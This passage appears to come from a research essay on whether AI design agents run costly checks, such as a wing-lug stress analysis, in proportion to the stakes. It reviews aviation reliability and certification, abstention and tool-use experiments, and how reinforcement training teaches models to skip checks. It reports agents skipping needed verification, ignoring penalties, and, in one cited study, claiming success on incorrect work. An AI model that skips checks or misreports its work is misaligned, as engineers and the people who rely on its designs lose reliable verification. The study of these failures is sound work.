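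In the example of the grounded fleet, the stress analysis was worth its cost if the model's error rate was above about 0.0028%. The model would therefore need about 107,000 cases without an error before its record justified skipping the analysis. If it made one error, it would need about 169,000 cases in total. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.001%, well below the threshold, would have only about a one-in-three chance of completing 107,000 cases without an error.

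Someone also has to find out the right answer in each case. If that takes a $50,000 stress analysis, the record costs about $5.4 billion, more than twice the $2 billion loss it is supposed to prevent. A company could collect the cases from projects in which it ran the analysis anyway, but it would have to keep checking for years before it could stop. The analysis in the example also misses 10% of errors, so the record would show fewer errors than actually occurred.

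A track record is much more useful when less is at stake. In the test-rig example, where the break-even error rate was 56%, four correct answers in a row would be enough to skip the stress analysis. Skipping the $20 hand formula would take about 4,300 correct answers in a row. By the same calculation, showing that the catastrophic failure rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour requires three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years to log those hours.

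A clean record, like Kotte's confidence thresholds, applies only to cases similar to the ones it came from, and new aircraft designs often fall outside the range of earlier ones. A perfect record on 107,000 aluminium lugs would be weak evidence about a lug made by a new process or bolted to a carbon-fibre spar. The FAA's demand for more tests on new kinds of structure follows the same logic.

### Butler and Finelli on software reliability

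In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that software is reliable enough for life-critical uses, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

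One possible shortcut is to track how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of bug removal. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

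Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second then fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Language models from different developers also tend to give the same wrong answers, so agreement among several models is similarly weak evidence that an answer is correct.

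Testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could easily run the system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

This argument applies less directly to a design agent. Butler and Finelli were writing about software such as flight controls, which may process ten or more inputs a second. They conceded that testers could measure extreme reliability in a system that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly in tests. If the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months. A design agent is closer to this case, since it makes important decisions fairly rarely and testers could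 run 107,000 questions through it quickly. But testers must also determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, and in engineering that often requires the same check that the record is supposed to replace.

Other specialists in software reliability reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judged that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's development data, because its writers lacked confidence in the available methods.

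### Independent verification and tool qualification

Since nobody can measure such low error rates directly, aviation authorities depend on processes for finding errors. One is *independent verification*, in which someone other than the author checks the work. DO-178C, the main industry standard for aircraft software, requires more of the checks to be independent the more harm a software fault could do.

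For aircraft systems, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By that standard, a stress analysis that uses a load supplied by the agent is not independent of the agent's proposal.

*Tool qualification* means showing that a software tool is dependable enough for engineers to use its output without checking it. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates part of the work and nobody verifies the result. The requirements are stricter for tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software than for tools that could only fail to detect one.

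EASA (2026) applied this principle to AI tools in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A manufacturer could therefore either verify a design model's proposals in this way or qualify the model.

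Qualifying a language model would be difficult. EASA noted that the behaviour of learned systems, unlike that of conventional software, may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that performance can change with the data, the setting or a model update. A manufacturer that switched to a newer model might have to repeat much of the qualification. A stress analysis applies to the lug itself, so it stays valid whichever model proposed the design.

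### Rules for AI on board and AI used in design

Most new aviation rules on AI concern systems that help to operate aircraft or manage traffic. EASA sorts these systems by how they work with people, from software that only processes information, through assistants and systems that act under human oversight, to automation with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and provide a framework that it could later extend to other areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for each area. In June 2026, EASA also proposed a third edition of its technical guidance. The specifications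 were still a proposal when EASA described this work in September.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint group in 2019 to develop one for machine learning.

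An agent that proposes a design for a wing lug does not run on the aircraft, so rules for onboard AI do not cover it. EASA's principle for tools and the ordinary rules for the part are more relevant. The lug has to meet the same strength requirements whether an engineer or a language model chose its thickness.

### An untested assumption about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

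Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed that assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing had classified the problem as major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly. Safety rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so the assumption about pilots made it acceptable to rely on one sensor.

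Boeing did test pilots' reactions in a simulator, which reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause but not the sensor fault behind it. On the accident flights, the fault also made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to deal with all of this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the result catastrophic. Indonesian investigators of the first crash listed the assumptions about pilots among the contributing factors, but noted that these assumptions followed industry guidance at the time.

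Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA, as the law instructed, gave more attention to failure modes and pilots' response times in the 2024 guidance. Manufacturers that rely on pilots to correct a failure should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time. Complicated cases may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all.

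The 737 MAX shows that a wrong assumption can go uncorrected through a long safety process if later steps depend on it. The simulator test gave false reassurance because it left out the conditions that made the assumption wrong. However, people at Boeing made these errors without a language model, and a single disaster cannot show how often safety assessments contain such errors or whether a model would make more of them than engineers do.

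### Whether certification would catch the errors anyway

If every new aircraft has to pass certification, an agent could perhaps skip its own checks and rely on later tests to catch its mistakes. The calculation from the fleet example partly supports this objection. Suppose certification catches 99% of wrong lugs, and each one caught at that stage costs $20 million in redesign, new parts and delay. The average loss from a wrong lug then falls from $2 billion to about $40 million. The break-even error rate for the $50,000 stress analysis rises from 0.0028% to about 0.14%, so a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time could reasonably skip the analysis.

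If certification catches only 90% of wrong lugs, the average loss is $218 million, the break-even rate is about 0.025%, and the same model should run the analysis. The decision therefore depends heavily on what share of the agent's errors certification would catch.

Certification is better at finding a weak part than a wrong load. A test to ultimate load has a good chance of exposing a lug that is too weak for the correct load. But if engineers have the load wrong, they may use the same wrong load to plan the test, and the lug will pass. The FAA tells manufacturers to review whether the test loads were representative, which helps only if the reviewers have another source for the load. The reviewers are less independent if the same model proposes the design, writes the analysis and drafts the test plan, or if they use that model to help them read the results. EASA warns that people may trust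 AI too much and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Reviewers also have limited time. An agent that makes 10,000 design decisions with an error rate of 0.1% produces about ten errors. If its own checks catch 90% of them, only about one reaches certification. If it skips those checks, all ten do, and reviewers who catch the same share of errors will miss ten times as many. Reviewers may catch a smaller share if agents also increase the number of designs and documents each person has to review.

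Skipping the analysis may not save much money either. Most of the evidence in structural certification comes from analysis, so the manufacturer will probably have to analyse the final lug at some point. Early analysis can reveal a mistake before a colleague has sized the bolts or a supplier has cut the metal. The strongest reason to wait is that early designs change often. A detailed analysis is largely wasted if the team replaces the lug the following week, so the hand formula is enough until the design settles.

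## Whether current models check more when more is at stake

To follow the break-even rule, a model has to behave differently when only the stakes change, as they do between the grounded fleet and the test rig. Researchers have mostly tested this with exam questions, letting the model abstain rather than run a check. Most of the models they tested answered almost as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

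### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, put exam questions to 11 models under a stated scoring rule. A right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ set at 1, 5, 25 or 100. The prompt asked the model to maximise its expected score. If p is the chance that its answer is right, answering is better than abstaining when

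p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure at a penalty of 1, 96% sure at 25 and 99% sure at 100.

The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed either figure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 answers, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of 0.56 points per question, while one that never answers loses nothing.

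Some models abstained more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of the questions with no stated penalty and on 20.76% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.56% to 10.94%. The best model got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so abstaining on a fifth still left some heavily penalized mistakes.

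In one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that instructions cannot produce this kind of caution and that models have to learn it in training. They then trained small models with the penalty built into the score.

Abstaining in this test resembles buying a perfect check. Compared with a right answer, abstaining scores one point lower and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points lower, so abstaining is the better choice when the chance of error exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). This break-even rate is about 1% at the highest penalty. For the grounded fleet it was 0.0028%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 36,000, so the test's stakes were mild by the standards of aircraft design. However, a model that runs a stress analysis can still deliver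 a design, whereas one that abstains gives up on the question. Models may therefore be more willing to check than to abstain, so these abstention rates do not predict how often a design agent would run an analysis.

### Confidence that does not guide the decision

A model might ignore the penalty because it cannot tell which of its answers are doubtful. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking ten models to state their confidence as well as choose whether to answer, under the same scoring rule with penalties from 0.1 to 100. As the penalty rose, stated confidence stayed level, as it should, because the stakes do not affect whether an answer is right. The models' decisions about whether to answer should have changed, but they barely did.

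The clearest failures came on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 and above, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Wang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with this rule, using the confidence it had just stated. The share that matched ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

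The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions with those the rule gives for their stated confidence. They divided scores by 1 + λ, which keeps the worst possible score close to −1 at high penalties. Abstaining always scores 0. GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

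They fell short of zero because their confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence on these questions differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points on GPQA. A harness that applies the rule for the model therefore helps most when the model's confidence is roughly accurate, and that confidence may be least accurate for new kinds of structure.

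The test relies on the confidence that models state, and their decisions might follow a better estimate that they do not report. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered nearly every question and missed most of them, so any estimate that justified answering that often would have been badly wrong.

### Whether newer models do better

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from 2026, on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have no proper answer, for example because information is missing, so the model should refuse. Each question has its own penalty for a mistake. To set the penalties, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm. A statistical method then turned those choices into a scale. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ranking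 correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1. It rewards right answers and proper refusals, and subtracts the penalty for each wrong answer and two points for each needless refusal. The table compares older and newer models from the same developers.

| Older and newer model | Overall score | Right answers where one exists | Proper refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735, 0.730 | 61%, 75% | 80%, 62% |
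| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.813, 0.823 | 72%, 62% | 87%, 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.751, 0.753 | 55%, 56% | 87%, 88% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.757, 0.768 | 61%, 68% | 88%, 85% |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | 0.743, 0.765 | 59%, 63% | 86%, 86% |

Four of the five newer models scored slightly higher. GPT-5.6 Sol solved many more questions than GPT-5 but also answered many more that it should have refused, so its overall score fell slightly. All these models were tested with reasoning switched off. In a separate test of four models, reasoning increased right answers and reduced proper refusals in all four. The overall score of GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.699 to 0.732 at its highest reasoning setting, while that of MiMo V2.5 fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

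A higher score does not show that a model is more cautious when the stakes are higher. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost less than GPT-5.6 Sol in the subjects with the highest stakes, but it also attempted only 43% of all questions, compared with 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is equally cautious in every subject would show the same pattern. Telling general caution from sensitivity to stakes would require asking the same question with different stakes, which Lei and colleagues did not do.

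When four models were asked to consider the risk of each question before answering, three improved their scores less than they did with a general hint about refusing. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the hint added 0.105 and the request added 0.004. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more from the request (0.144) than from the hint (0.122). Some newer models refuse better than their predecessors, but there is little sign that they judge the stakes better. Developers have since released stronger models, which could behave differently.

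Newer models can be very willing to use an easy, reliable check. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to report an assignment and could look it up with a verification tool. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time. However, the instructions invited it to verify, and the stakes never changed, so the results don't show whether it checks more when more is at stake or checks everything regardless.

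Developers can also increase checking with a setting that controls how much effort a model puts into a task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared low and high settings on a coding benchmark, and all eight models made more checks at the high setting. This was true both of tasks they passed at both settings and of tasks they failed at both, so the extra checks often did not change whether the model passed. An engineering team could raise the setting for a wing fitting and lower it for a cabin bracket, but then a person would be judging the stakes instead of the model.

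### The gap between knowing and doing

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied tool calls instead of abstention. They first had each model attempt every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether it called the tool.

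Small models from the Qwen and Llama families did not match their tool use to their need for a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems.

| Model | Needed the calculator but did not call it | Called it without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

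Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on only a quarter of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B called it on three-quarters of such problems, but also on 45% of those it could reliably solve alone. On the factual questions, mismatches between need and use ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%, and Qwen3-8B now skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones.

To find where the decision goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained one *probe*, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to predict whether the model needed a tool, and a second to predict whether it would call one. Both did much better than chance, although the first was weaker on factual questions than on arithmetic.

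Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If recognizing that it needs a tool led a model to call one, the two directions should be similar. They were partly similar in some middle layers, but nearly at right angles in the last layers, just before the model begins its reply. The same thing happened in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, its final-layer values were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

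The researchers then traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the mismatches, the first probe detected the need correctly, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's reading was strong, so borderline cases do not explain the mismatches.

The researchers reduced mismatches by forcing a tool call whenever the probe detected a need and blocking the call otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama. Asking the models whether they needed a tool worked much less well. Llama answered "no" to every factual question, though by the ten-run test it needed help with about 28% of them.

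"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probe finds. The researchers trained it on the results of the ten runs, so its success shows that the hidden states contain information that helps predict those results, but the model may never use that information as a measure of its own uncertainty. Long sums are also harder than short ones, so the arithmetic probe may partly detect length. Length doesn't indicate how hard a question about the thickness of a lug is, so the weaker results on factual questions are the better guide for engineering.

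The ten-run test is also too lenient for aircraft. A model that answers correctly ten times in a row could still have an error rate as high as 26%, by the formula for clean records. The definition of need also leaves out stakes, so it could label a stress analysis unnecessary when the analysis is well worth running.

### Checks that depend on irrelevant details

If need and stakes have little effect on whether a model checks, something else must determine it. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) found two irrelevant influences on checking in a simulated task where a model had to open a door. A register listed which key worked. The model could open the door immediately or inspect the key first, and the instructions explained that an inspection would only repeat the information in the register.

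Yin ran 48 versions of the task. When the conversation began with the task, the model inspected the key first in 14 of them. When a user's remark that penguins are birds and the reply "Understood" came before the task, the model made no inspections. Longer passages about penguins had the same effect. The model chose the same key with and without the short exchange, and the door always opened, so a test that recorded only success would not have shown the difference.

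In a separate experiment with one door and two working keys, the order of the tools affected whether the model inspected first. It did so in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Yin later asked the model to explain its choices in four of these sessions, twice each. It cited caution where it had checked and the register where it had not, and never mentioned the order of the tools.

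The experiment used one model, deepseek-flash, with reasoning off and prompts in Chinese. In several other versions of the task, the model never inspected anything. The inspections gave no new information, so the model was right to skip them, and the remark about penguins reduced unnecessary work. Yin's results do not show that small talk would make an agent skip a useful stress analysis, but they do show that anyone measuring how often agents check should vary the tool order and the preceding conversation. Otherwise, these could produce a difference that looks like a response to stakes.

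### Choosing what to check on a limited budget

A design agent inherits many facts from earlier work and cannot recheck them all. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied which ones models choose to recheck. In the main scenario, an agent managing a business received six one-line notes and could look up the source records of two. According to one note, a certain discount had lost customers and nobody should use it again. In half of the episodes, this warning had been withdrawn in a newer record, which the agent could find only by looking up that note. A competitor then cut its prices, making the discount a tempting response.

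The six models in this run, from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, looked up the warning in 20.1% of cases. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, they looked up the same note in 66.9% of cases. Stating a limit firmly apparently led the models to treat the matter as settled. An earlier study by Nakayashiki found that agents use most of their checks on notes that support the plan they already have.

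The models followed the warning in 116 of the 150 episodes where it was out of date. They could use the newer record when they saw it, and they made the right choice in all 32 episodes where they looked it up themselves. When Nakayashiki replaced one of their two lookups with a lookup of the newer record, right choices rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The same change raised right choices from 92 to 247 out of 250 across ten other models.

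With one lookup, the models chose the warning 5.3% of the time, below the 17% expected from random choice. With four lookups, they chose it 88.7% of the time, above the 67% expected at random. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note had no measurable benefit. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the available actions worked much better, raising right choices from 16 out of 150 to all 150 in a version with three such notes.

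That instruction suited the scenario because the outdated limit always applied to the tempting action. In a real project, the fact that most needs checking may not look like a limit. The models in the experiment also erred on the side of caution, rejecting an option that had become acceptable. For the lug, the dangerous case is an old note that gives the load as settled, although a later analysis has raised it. An agent that likewise failed to check that note would size the lug for too small a load, but Nakayashiki did not test a case like this.

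Individual models varied widely and were not always consistent between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to look up the outdated warning in 24% of episodes in the first run and 64% in a later repeat, and Nakayashiki could not explain the change. A team that measures an agent's checking habits once therefore cannot assume they will stay the same.

### The missing engineering test

None of these experiments measures how often the model runs the check when only the consequences of an engineering mistake change. Searches in late 2026 found no published experiment that does, although one may exist.

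The closest studies vary factors other than the stakes. *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026) gave agents a chemical-process simulator and a valve setting to correct, and compared two sets of instructions about when to rerun the simulator after a change. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measured how often agents using computer-aided design software report success on incorrect work, and compared models and workflows.

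*MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds engineering simulations and consults an engineer if it is unsure what to do or considers a choice too important to make alone. Consulting on important choices depends on the model recognising them, and the abstention experiments give little reason to assume it will.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a useful starting point for a direct test. Its agents plan with incomplete records and can ask a person for missing facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much worse the plan becomes without each fact. Researchers can use this to see whether agents ask about the facts that matter most. An engineering version could replace the person with a stress analysis and use the break-even formula to calculate the value of each run of the analysis.

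Such a test could give a model the same 10 mm lug and the same analysis at the same price many times, changing only whether the lug belongs to a test rig, a cabin fitting or a wing. Describing the part would be more realistic than stating a penalty in points, and it would test whether the model can work out the stakes. To pass, a model would have to run the analysis for the wing and skip it for the test rig, so always checking or never checking would fail. If the true checking rate rose from 30% to 50% between two parts, about 90 attempts with each would usually be enough to detect the change. The researchers could keep the cost low by returning stored results instead of running the analysis each time.

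## How ordinary training reduces checking

The models that ignored the stakes in these experiments had already been trained, and training makes whatever behavior earns the most reward more frequent. If checking reduces the reward and the mistakes it would catch almost never appear during training, skipping the check earns slightly more reward nearly every time. However, some researchers have found the opposite problem, in which training leads models to call tools far too often.

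### Eight correct attempts

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and a program gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

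The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at choosing a thickness for the wing lug, and all eight are right and earn 1 point. Four of them ran a stress analysis, which costs 0.1 points, so they end up with 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Each unchecked attempt therefore has an advantage of +1, and each checked attempt has −1. (Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation and get ±0.94.)

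If the developer cuts the penalty for a check to 0.001 points, the average becomes 0.9995 and the standard deviation 0.0005. The advantages are still +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) proves that this happens in any group where every attempt is right and the attempts differ only in how many penalized calls they made. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives a similar result for small bonuses, as long as they are well above the tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. In these groups, a very small penalty therefore discourages checks as strongly as a larger one.

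Training also discourages each check more strongly as checks become rarer. If seven of eight attempts skip the analysis, the one that runs it has an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight skip it, their rewards are identical, so the group has no effect on training and cannot bring the checks back.

### The failure that training rarely sees

Suppose checked attempts never fail and unchecked attempts fail once in 10,000. If each group has four unchecked attempts, about one group in 2,500 contains a failure. Training on the other groups discourages checking.

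| Group of eight, four of them checked | Checked and right | Unchecked and right | Unchecked and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right, check costs 0.1 | −1 | +1 | none |
| All right, check costs 0.001 | −1 | +1 | none |
| One wrong and earning 0, check costs 0.1 | +0.24 | +0.56 | −2.62 |
| One wrong with an enormous penalty | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Even in a group with a failure, the unchecked attempts that happened to be right do at least as well as the checked ones. A larger penalty for failure barely helps because, as *TAP* (2026) shows, the advantage of a single failure in a group of G attempts cannot fall below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight. At that limit, the four checked attempts gain a total advantage of about 1.5 from the one group with a failure and lose about 10,000 in the other 2,499. These totals are rough because the share of checked attempts changes during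 training.

Whether the model should stop checking depends on how many points an error loses. By the break-even rule, a check that subtracts 0.1 points and prevents one error per 10,000 uses is worth running only if an error loses more than 1,000 points. The model is right to stop checking when the loss is one point, but GRPO still trains it to skip the check when the loss is 10,000 points and it should check every time.

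Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids this problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the key difference between such methods. With a loss of 10,000 points, the four checked attempts would gain about 5,000 in the group with the failure and lose a total of about 500 across all the other groups, so on average training would favour checking. But nearly all of that gain comes from one group in 2,500, and a training run that happened to contain no failure would still teach the model to skip checking.

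*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of a model's writing when rewards were noisy, because the division had magnified meaningless differences. It found little difference when rewards were sparse but not noisy. *When Should a VLM Look?* keeps the division for correctness but leaves it out for the penalty for tool calls. In the lug example, a penalty of 0.1 then gives advantages of ±0.05, and a penalty of 0.001 gives ±0.0005. A small penalty therefore has a small effect, although it still discourages the check. None of these variants makes the rare failure appear more often, which would require changing the training tasks.

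### Agents that stopped using their tools

In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same training software for six kinds of task. In one, the agent turned a question into a database query and could run the query before submitting it. This resembles an engineering check because running the query tests the proposal. After several dozen training steps, the agent ran far fewer queries. Jiang and colleagues concluded that it had gradually memorised the results it could expect and no longer needed the database for most simple questions.

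The trained agent cut back on checks even though it still got about 16% of the questions wrong on Spider, a standard test of database queries. Similarly, an agent trained on a fixed set of ordinary lugs could learn what the stress analysis usually shows, then skip the analysis for a lug made from a new alloy.

By contrast, the search agents in the same project searched much more as training went on. Jiang and colleagues thought this was because the questions depended on information in web pages, which contain too much to memorise. Agents that answered questions about images stopped using their tools within a few steps unless the reward specifically encouraged tool use.

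Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) studied this last pattern in detail in *Diversity Over Frequency*. Their agent answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs, such as which of two was higher, and could zoom in on part of the picture. They trained it from a model that other researchers had already taught to zoom. The reward depended only on the final answer, so zooming did not lower it. Even so, the share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy on a test of 5,250 questions rose to 59.2%.

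To find out whether the tool mattered, Kim and colleagues repeated the training under different conditions.

| Training condition | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | About 2% | 59.2% |
| No tool at any stage | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Extra term to keep attempts varied | About 3% | 62.9% |
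| Extra term to keep attempts varied, no tool | 0% | 57.8% |

By the end of training, the most accurate agent rarely used the zoom tool, but it did worse when trained without it. Kim and colleagues compared the tool to scaffolding, which helps the model learn and then becomes unnecessary. They found the same pattern with medical images and a wider set of tools. The bonus for tool calls raised tool use to 100% but accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so rewarding calls for their own sake does not ensure that they are useful.

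However, scaffolding is a poor description of a stress analysis. Zooming shows more of a picture the model already has, whereas a stress analysis can reveal that a particular lug is too weak. Running analyses during training would not give the model the result for a new design.

Tool use can fall even when tool calls aren't penalised, because of how training assigns credit. Kim and colleagues suspected that training favours direct answers because they are shorter and simpler, but tool use still fell when they used a method that reduces the bias towards short attempts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies a more specific cause. When an attempt fails, training makes everything the model wrote in it less likely, including its tool calls. If failed attempts contain more tool-call text than successful ones, training discourages calls overall. Failed attempts also tend to be longer,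 partly because models call a tool again after an error, and some versions of the algorithm give longer attempts more weight. The same could happen to an engineering agent that often had to rerun crashed simulations, because training would discourage the reruns along with the mistakes.

### Agents that used their tools too much

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026), Zeng, You and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary training. They gave 16 models school mathematics problems, with and without the option of running Python code. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without Python in at least four of eight attempts, and as hard otherwise.

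| Models | Accuracy on easy problems, without and with the tool | Accuracy on hard problems, without and with the tool | Calls per easy and hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, used through their developers' services | 93.2%, 86.4% | 16.4%, 46.0% | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2%, 89.9% | 18.3%, 29.1% | 1.42, 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8%, 81.3% | 14.1%, 15.6% | 0.86, 0.93 |

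On average, the tool lowered accuracy on easy problems and raised it on hard ones, but the models called it almost equally often on both. Zeng and colleagues attributed the losses on easy problems to unnecessary calls, which they said add text that disrupts the model's reasoning.

How the problems were sorted may account for part of this pattern. Some problems counted as easy because the model had been lucky on them without the tool. If the same eight attempts were also used to measure accuracy without the tool, that figure is a little too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones. But luck is unlikely to explain the largest drops, such as Llama-3.2-3B's from 88.6% to 39.4%. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B, did better with the tool even on easy problems.

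To measure more precisely what models could do alone, Zeng and colleagues had them answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. When Qwen3-8B had the tool, it still made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, and it often made none on problems it got right less than 20% of the time. The researchers concluded that models misjudge what they know, and their results show both underestimates and overestimates.

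Zeng and colleagues then tracked tool use during training on mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They explained the increase with a version of the break-even rule in which, if the reward doesn't penalize calls, a call is worthwhile even if it makes a right answer only one part in 10,000 more likely.

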